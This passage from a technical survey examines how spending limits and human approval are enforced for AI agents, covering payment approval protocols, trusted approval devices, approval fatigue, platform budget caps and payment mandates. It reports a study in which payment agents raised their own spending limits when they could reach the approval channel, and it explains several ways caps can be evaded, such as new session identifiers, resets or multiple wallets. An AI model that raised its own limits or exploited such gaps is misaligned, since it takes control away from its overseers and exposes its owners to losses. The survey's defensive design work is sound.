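6. The software that connects to the bank recomputes the digest from the actual payment instruction, uses up the credential and sends the payment.

No person takes part. If this is the first payment of the month, the agent has 21,200 dollars left.

Later, the agent proposes to pay 50,000 dollars to a new vendor. This is ten times its limit for one payment, and the vendor isn't on its approved list. The agent may propose such a payment but can't make it. Jane, the finance director, may approve payments of up to 100,000 dollars, but those above 25,000 dollars also need a second approver. (The agent's monthly limit is also 25,000 dollars, but the two limits are unrelated.) Both people approve the same digest. The system then repeats its checks and can issue a credential for this one payment. If somebody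 changes the vendor's bank account after the first approval, the digest changes too, and both people have to approve again.

The agent's standing limits remain at 5,000 and 25,000 dollars and still apply to its next proposal. The approvers use their own authority for the payment and don't transfer any of it to the agent, so someone without authority to make a payment can't authorise it by clicking "approve". Jane's power to delegate also has limits, which Acme's governing body set in the company's authority record. The governing body would have to amend that record to give the agent a larger standing allowance than it permits.

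However, the scenario sets no monthly limit on what Jane can approve. She and the second approver could approve ten 50,000-dollar proposals in one month, for a total of 500,000 dollars, without exceeding any stated limit. These payments can't count against the agent's 25,000-dollar allowance, because each is larger than the allowance itself. To limit the total, Acme would also need a cumulative account for approved payments, similar to the exception account in the Irreversibility Budget.

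Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't stop someone from deceiving an authorised person about a payment's purpose, or approvers from colluding. The digest ensures that Acme pays what Jane and her colleague approved, but the invoice may be false.

### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that payment agents often raised their own spending limits when they had access to the means of approval. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning that an agent can't take the power of approval away from the person who holds it.

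Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a service can't tell whether a person or an agent gave an approval if every message between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls. The service receives only the messages, so it can't distinguish the two if the agent can read everything the person receives and send everything the person could send. Clearer instructions to the agent don't change this.

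Their remedy is a trusted device outside the agent's control. Such a device must meet two conditions:

- Between the person and the device, either the device can show the person something that the agent can't read, or the person can give the device an answer that the agent can't forge.
- Between the device and the service, one side must likewise be able to send the other something that the agent can't read or forge, depending on the direction.

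A security key with a button but no screen fails the first condition. Pressing the button shows that a person agreed to something, but the agent's computer supplies the description of what they agreed to. Codes sent by text message or email don't meet the conditions either. Some hardware wallets (small devices that store keys for digital currency) have their own screens and could meet both conditions, but they would need an app written for the purpose.

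Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign, which uses an ordinary phone. When the person registers the phone, it creates a signing key that nobody can export from its secure hardware. Google's or Apple's certification system lets the service verify that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. To approve a higher spending limit, the person reads the exact request on the phone and confirms it with a fingerprint or face scan. The phone signs the request, and the service checks the signature before changing the limit.

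Because nobody can export the key, the person can't hand it to the agent to avoid being asked for approval. They can still approve requests without reading them, but they can't plausibly claim afterwards that the agent gave the approval. Breckenridge and colleagues call this property "strong I-HITL". A device whose key the owner can copy provides only the weaker version, which assumes that the owner won't share the key.

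Countersign depends on the phone's operating system to display requests correctly. On an iPhone, the service can't check whether the phone is jailbroken. On Android, it can check for similar tampering at each approval, but it may miss an attack that began after the phone last started. The prototype also has no procedure for replacing a lost key, and adding one would create another way to gain control of the limit.

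The formal model behind Countersign does not account for reuse of an approval, so a signed request to "add 300 dollars" could take effect again in a later session. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest adding a unique number to each request when a service needs a fresh approval every time. The service would need to keep a record of the numbers it had accepted, much as CapLease does with approvals.

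The tests used wallets from Circle, a company that provides digital-currency accounts for agents. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm a change to a spending limit. Breckenridge and colleagues reported their findings to Circle on 22 September 2026, and the company added a warning to its documentation. Circle now advises users, "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account," and tells them to enter the code themselves. Breckenridge and colleagues consider this advice sensible, but it relies on every user to keep the email account separate from the agent. They recommend that Circle also require approval through a trusted device for changes to the limit.

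Resetting a limit needs the same protection as raising it. Circle's *Skill*, a page of instructions for agents, requires a code from a human for both. On Circle's service, a reset replaces the user's own limit with the default of 100 USDC a month (USDC is a digital currency tied to the dollar). If a user has set a monthly limit of 20 USDC, a reset raises it fivefold, unless another limit still applies.

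### A count that time does not reset

EU rules for contactless card payments offer a precedent for linking resets to a person. Article 11 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a bank accept a contactless payment of up to 50 euros without strong authentication, which requires two independent forms of proof, such as a card and a PIN. In addition, either the earlier contactless payments since the last strong authentication must total no more than 150 euros, or there must have been no more than five in a row since then.

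The card's allowance doesn't reset with time, so a thief without the PIN gains nothing by waiting until next month. An agent with a monthly budget, however, gets its full balance back on the first of each month. If a manager had to authenticate to restore the purchasing agent's 2,000 dollars, a forgotten agent would eventually stop spending.

But entering a PIN doesn't show that the cardholder has reviewed the earlier payments. Someone who enters it to buy groceries resets the card's count without seeing a list of those payments. The rule therefore limits how much can be spent without a new sign that the cardholder is present, but it doesn't limit total spending over a year.

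A company could set stricter requirements for a reset. Blackburn and colleagues point out that European payment rules also require authentication codes to be linked to a specific amount and payee. A reset code could likewise authorize only one stated change, such as restoring 2,000 dollars for April, and the manager's device could show what the agent had bought since the last reset. The manager would then have the relevant information, but could still approve the reset without reading it.

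### Habitual approval

People who receive many requests may stop examining them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and attributes it to the program's default of asking before it runs commands or modifies files. Parkinson and colleagues, citing that post, report that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

People may have approved most requests because most were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless. How often they approve requests they should refuse would be more informative. They may also give requests to run code less attention than a request to pay $50,000.

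Other evidence also suggests that people try to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62 per cent of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures while promoting an alternative in which a classifier reviews commands, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, the figures suggest that frequent requests can lead people to replace one-off approvals with standing permission.

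Requiring a second approver helps only if both people examine the request. If each independently misses half of bad requests, together they miss a quarter, but if the second trusts the first without checking, they still miss half.

Combining requests, as in the single question about 22 private repositories, can reduce the number of decisions and make an unusual pattern easier to notice. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts the issuer holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, because a malicious instruction may have shaped the agent's own explanation. They propose a user study that compares combined and individual requests by measuring how often owners approve malicious requests and how long owners take to decide.

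### Drained budgets and generous limits

An attacker who can't get past a limit may still use up the budget and block legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues classify this as an attack on availability, not a failure of safety, and recommend an audit when a budget is unexpectedly empty. The attacker doesn't need to complete any purchases, since holding reservations also keeps money from other agents.

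A drained budget can also weaken the limit indirectly. Once ordinary orders fail, staff have to approve exceptions quickly, and a malicious request may be harder to notice among many urgent ones. Mohammadi therefore argues for limiting the rate of exceptions and auditing them. But an attacker could use up the permitted exceptions too, so a company may need to reserve some for essential work.

The easiest way to avoid interrupting managers with requests for approval is to set a high limit from the start. Suppose a purchasing agent usually spends 1,700 dollars a month but needs 3,000 in its busiest month. With a limit of 3,000 dollars, it would never need to request more, but in an ordinary month it could spend 1,300 dollars by mistake. A limit of 2,000 dollars would reduce this to 300, but the agent would occasionally have to ask for approval. Managers notice every interruption but may never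 learn which losses a lower limit prevented, so complaints tend to push limits upwards.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing possible settings for elastic least privilege on records of past tasks, both harmless and malicious, to find a budget that rarely interrupts harmless work but runs out early during a burst of malicious requests. The owner could then choose among several settings that balance interruption and risk differently. Past records may be a poor guide when the agent's work changes. A manager who raises the limit for a busy month may also forget to lower it again. If the increase expires by default, the limit returns to 2,000 dollars unless somebody extends the increase.

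## What agent platforms enforce today

Most of the controls that agent platforms offer cap the cost of running the AI model, not the cost of what a purchasing agent buys. Some reset with every session, while others keep a daily or monthly total.

### Caps on a single session

Anthropic's session budget covers the tokens that the models read and write, web searches at $10 per thousand, and running time at 8 cents an hour. The service checks the total before each model request and pauses the session once the total reaches the cap. A request already under way still finishes, so each parallel thread can overshoot by at most the cost of one request, which matters less under a larger cap. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a demonstration from Anthropic's collection of code examples, gave a research agent a cap of 10 cents, and the session paused at 12.

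Sub-agents in a session share its budget, so an agent can't raise its spending limit by dividing its work among them. A customer can also set a budget on a deployment, a standing configuration that starts sessions, for example on a schedule. But Anthropic copies that budget to each new session, so a deployment with a 20-dollar budget that starts 120 sessions a month can spend up to 2,400 dollars a month.

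Software with permission to update a paused session can raise or remove the cap, and the work then resumes automatically. Avilla suggests that a supervising program could decide whether to change the cap. The budget would then limit the cost only if the program sometimes refused.

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from agents to model providers. Its *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes caps on the number of calls and the cost per session, such as 25 calls and 5 dollars. The gateway recognises a session by an identifier that the caller sends. An administrator can make the identifier compulsory, but the caller still chooses it, so a program that sends a new one can spend another 5 dollars. The counters also expire after an hour by default, so waiting restores a session's allowance.

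GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a soft cap for agents built with the Copilot software development kit. The software saves the session's total and continues from it when the session resumes. Once the budget runs out, the user decides whether the agent may continue.

### Totals that outlast the session

Cloudflare's gateway adds up the cost of requests over a rolling or fixed window. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* lets a customer set one budget for all traffic or separate budgets for each model, provider, user or agent. To set budgets by agent, the customer's software labels each request with the agent's identifier, and each new identifier gets a new budget. User labels can be more reliable, because Cloudflare's login service can attach the user's identity itself. A customer can also combine a budget for each agent with one for the whole gateway, and Cloudflare refuses a request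 if either has run out. But Cloudflare records the cost only when a request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit.

Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes a similar limit. The company's gateway ties the limit to the agent's registered name and resets it at the end of each period.

Ellipsis, a company that runs coding agents, limits an account's total spending over the last 1, 7 and 28 days. In June 2026, the default limits in Ellipsis' *Budgets* were $250, $2,500 and $10,000, and no single run could have a budget above $50. An account that stayed within the daily limit could spend at most $1,750 in a week and $7,000 in 28 days, so the longer limits would matter only if somebody raised the daily limit or the account overshot it.

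Spending could exceed the daily limit because Ellipsis checked the totals before each run. A run could start with $1 of the day's allowance left and then use its full $50. Under the newer rules in Ellipsis' *Account settings*, a paid request starts only if every applicable limit has room, so the check can also stop a run that has already begun. One piece of work can still receive more than one run's budget. Ellipsis' *Budgets* explains that, in code review, each later change submitted starts a new run with a new allocation. The limits on spending over the last day and the last seven days then restrict the total.

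Ellipsis also lets only signed-in owners and administrators change the limits, and it rejects changes made with an API key or a session's credential. Its API refuses changes to the session budget ceiling from the environments where agents run, in case somebody has planted malicious instructions in the code there.

LiteLLM also offers longer-lasting budgets for users, teams and access keys. These depend on a database, and LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that the gateway keeps serving requests past its overall limit without one. The gateway logs a single warning at startup. An administrator who misses it could believe a limit is in force when no database is tracking spending.

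AWS publishes advice on limiting agents' spending but leaves the design to its customers. Its *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day, with checks that run before each call and outside the agent's control loop. It also recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches the daily budget, so that busy but normal work doesn't stop abruptly. It suggests enforcing the limits with rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. A Cedar policy evaluates each request using the data supplied with it, so another component has to keep the day's total, and AWS doesn't specify which.

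### Alerts and hard stops

Model providers also limit what a whole organisation can spend, whichever agent or session spends it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification while requests continue, from hard limits, which cause requests to fail. A customer can set a monthly amount for an organisation or a project, but it becomes a hard limit only if the customer turns on enforcement. Spending can slightly exceed even a hard limit because OpenAI's systems take time to update.

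In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reported that project limits had stopped blocking requests and only sent notifications. The customer said OpenAI's support staff confirmed this and acknowledged that the documentation was wrong. The report comes from one user and predates the present hard limits, but it shows why a company should test a limit by trying to exceed it.

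Anthropic caps each organisation's spending per calendar month according to its usage tier. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps of 500, 1,000 and 200,000 dollars for the three standard tiers and no cap for customers with custom terms. Once an organisation reaches its cap, its requests fail until the first of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit. Customers can set lower limits for the organisation or for a workspace, a subdivision of the account. But a limit on the default workspace may not count sessions on Anthropic's hosted agent service, so a customer who relied on it could fail to limit spending by the agents most likely to run unattended. The organisation's limit includes those sessions.

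Anthropic also lets software change spending limits for customers on the Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide*, the account's primary owner creates a key with permission to do this, and members can request increases. An agent that obtained such a key could raise its own limit, so the key needs the same protection as the manager's approval device.

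The table compares the main limits on model usage.

| Limit | What it covers | Account charged | Survives a session? | Refill | When the check happens | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, session budget | Tokens, web searches and running time | The session | No | None | Before each model request, though requests in progress can pass the cap | Software or people able to update the session |
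| LiteLLM, session caps | Model calls and their cost | The session identifier | No, if the identifier changes | After an hour by default | Before each call, using costs recorded after earlier calls | Whoever configures the agent |
| Cloudflare, spend limits | Estimated cost of model requests | The gateway, or each agent, user, model or provider | Yes | Rolling or fixed window | Before each request, using costs recorded after earlier requests | Whoever configures the gateway |
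| Ellipsis, account limits | Paid requests | The account | Yes | Rolling windows of 1, 7 and 28 days | Before each paid request | Signed-in owners and administrators |
| AWS, guidance only | Model use, with separate caps on tool calls | The cycle, task or day | Only the daily budget | Daily | Before each call | The customer decides |
| OpenAI, hard limits | API spending | The organisation or project | Yes | Monthly | Against tracked spending, with a slight overshoot | People with permission to manage the settings |
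| Anthropic, monthly limits | API spending | The organisation or workspace | Yes | First day of the month | Against recorded spending | Anthropic sets the tier's cap, and customers can set lower ones |

### The 500-dollar session on two platforms

Suppose the purchasing agent's 500 dollars per session is the cost of running the model. The company still intends to spend at most 2,000 dollars a month, and the agent still runs 120 times.

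On Anthropic's hosted service, the company sets a 500-dollar budget on the deployment. Each session stops at about that amount and the next one starts with another 500 dollars, so the month can cost 60,000 dollars. The organisation's own cap would stop the agent far earlier on the two lower tiers, but on the highest standard tier Anthropic would allow the full amount.

If the company instead runs the agent through an OpenAI project with a hard limit of 2,000 dollars, four full sessions use up the limit. Requests in the fifth session fail, and the project stays blocked until the next monthly cycle unless somebody raises the limit. If the company sets the same limit but doesn't turn on enforcement, all 120 sessions can run, subject to the overall usage limit OpenAI has approved for the organisation.

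The project limit doesn't restrict a single session, so one faulty run could spend all 2,000 dollars on the first day. The company would also need a session cap, which it could enforce in its own software.

### What usage caps leave uncounted

The purchasing agent's $500 is for supplies, and neither platform counts spending on supplies. After Avilla raised the cap in the demonstration, the research agent finished its report, which took dozens of searches and had a total model cost of $1.83. If each of the purchasing agent's sessions cost the same, 120 sessions would cost about $220 in model time. The agent could spend $60,000 at the supplier in that month and stay far below both limits.

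The same applies to deletions and leaks. An agent can delete a database with one short command, and the cost of generating it is unrelated to the value of the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for or count individual page fetches, so if an agent leaked records by putting them in the web addresses it visited, only the tokens and running time would count against the budget. Falling prices make the mismatch worse, because if the cost of running a model falls by 90 per cent, an unchanged usage budget permits about ten times as many actions.

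An agent may also keep acting after its usage budget has run out. When an Anthropic session reaches its cap, a person can still confirm a tool call that the agent has already requested. Cloudflare lets customers switch an agent to a cheaper model when the main model's budget runs out. This is a sensible way to control costs, but the agent keeps its tools, and a less capable model may use them with worse judgement.

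Stopping every model request wouldn't always be safe either. If the budget ran out between two related actions, the agent might have cancelled the old paper contract but not yet signed the new one.

AWS treats tool calls as needing their own cap, mainly because of cost. Each call may carry an outside charge and return data that the model then has to process. A cap on calls would also stop an agent from deleting thousands of files one at a time. But limiting purchases by value requires a control at the point where money leaves the account.

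### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced, lets a user sign an "open mandate" that states what an agent may buy and under what conditions. For each purchase, the agent adds a "closed mandate" that names the exact payee and amount. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines two kinds of spending cap. An amount range limits each payment, while a budget limits the total of all payments under one reusable open mandate.

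For the purchasing agent, the company could set an amount range with a maximum of 500 dollars and a budget of 2,000. The budget would hold across any number of sessions but wouldn't refill, so the company would have to sign a new mandate each month. A separate condition limits how often the agent may pay, such as once a month and at most 12 times. If a mandate combined this with a budget of 1,000 dollars, the agent could spend 1,000 over the year, not 1,000 a month.

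A signed mandate can't change as the agent spends, so another party has to keep the running total. AP2 requires whoever evaluates the budget to track earlier payments and add each approved amount. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns this task to the credential provider, the service that supplies the means of payment, and to the payment network where one is involved. A mandate can allow several means of payment, such as a card and a bank transfer system. If different providers supply them, each provider sees only part of the spending, and the agent could spend the full budget through each one unless they share their totals.

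AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. This rule is meant to stop an agent from making several purchases under one mandate. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the provider still has to check. The specification leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later.

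The amount formats could also cause mistakes. AP2 expresses each payment in whole cents, so 27999 means $279.99, but its example budget is written as 1000.00. A program that compared the two figures without converting them would enforce a limit 100 times too small, and the opposite mistake would make the limit 100 times too large.

Farigate, a product that verifies agents' payment requests, doesn't yet enforce AP2's budget and recurrence conditions across several payments. It saves these conditions as evidence and lists enforcing them as future work. An auditor could therefore find overspending afterwards, but the software wouldn't prevent it.

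### Card networks and wallets

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* announces a public specification for signed records of what a cardholder has authorised an agent to do. AgentLair (2026), a blog by a vendor of agent software, lists limits on single amounts, total budgets and recurring payments among the specification's conditions, and gives the example of 200 dollars a month at grocery stores. As with AP2, the signed record can state the limit but not how much of it remains. The payment network sees the payment part of the record, so it would be well placed to keep a running total.

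PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* reports that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, has proposed a shared service that could hold the current status of each mandate, including mandates with cumulative spending limits. This might solve the problem that, when several providers are involved, each keeps only part of the total.

The spending limit in Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* covers one task. In Mastercard's example, a coffee shop asks an agent to set up its website, and the agent presents a plan with an estimated budget. The shop approves the plan by setting a spending limit, which covers all the suppliers the agent pays for the job. A new task would need a new approval.

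Stripe, by contrast, limits spending separately for each provider. Its service for agents buying web domains and other products has a default limit of 100 dollars a month per provider, according to Cloudflare. An agent that used ten providers could therefore spend 1,000 dollars a month. Stripe has since let customers change the cap for each provider and see their combined costs, though seeing the total doesn't limit it.

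Dakota, a payments platform, can limit both an agent's payments to each payee and its total payments within a time window. It also reports how much of each allowance remains. Without this information, an agent might schedule a payment that the platform rejects days later, on its due date. If a manager changes the limit, what the agent has already spent in the window still counts, and nobody can change the window's length. In the case of the broken printer, the manager could therefore raise the monthly limit from 2,000 to 2,300 dollars without resetting the agent's recorded spending to zero.

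A wallet's spending limit applies only to that wallet. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software can already control a wallet on a public blockchain without the identity checks a bank would require. If an owner moves money to several wallets, each may stay within its own limit while their combined spending is uncapped.

### Incidents and measurements

There appears to be no public report of an agent on one of these platforms exceeding an intended total by starting new sessions. Nobody seems to have measured how often customers' agents reach their spending limits, how far they overshoot, or how often customers raise the limits. Almost everything known about these controls comes from the companies that sell them. Avilla's single run demonstrates one feature but does not stress-test it.

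The absence of reports is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Each session would look normal in the platform's records because it stayed within its limit, and the customer might notice only a larger bill at the end of the month. Companies also have little reason to publish such losses. Platforms already record what each session cost and which customer paid for it, but to measure how often this happens, they would also need to know the monthly total each customer intended. A customer who has set only a session limit has never told them that total.
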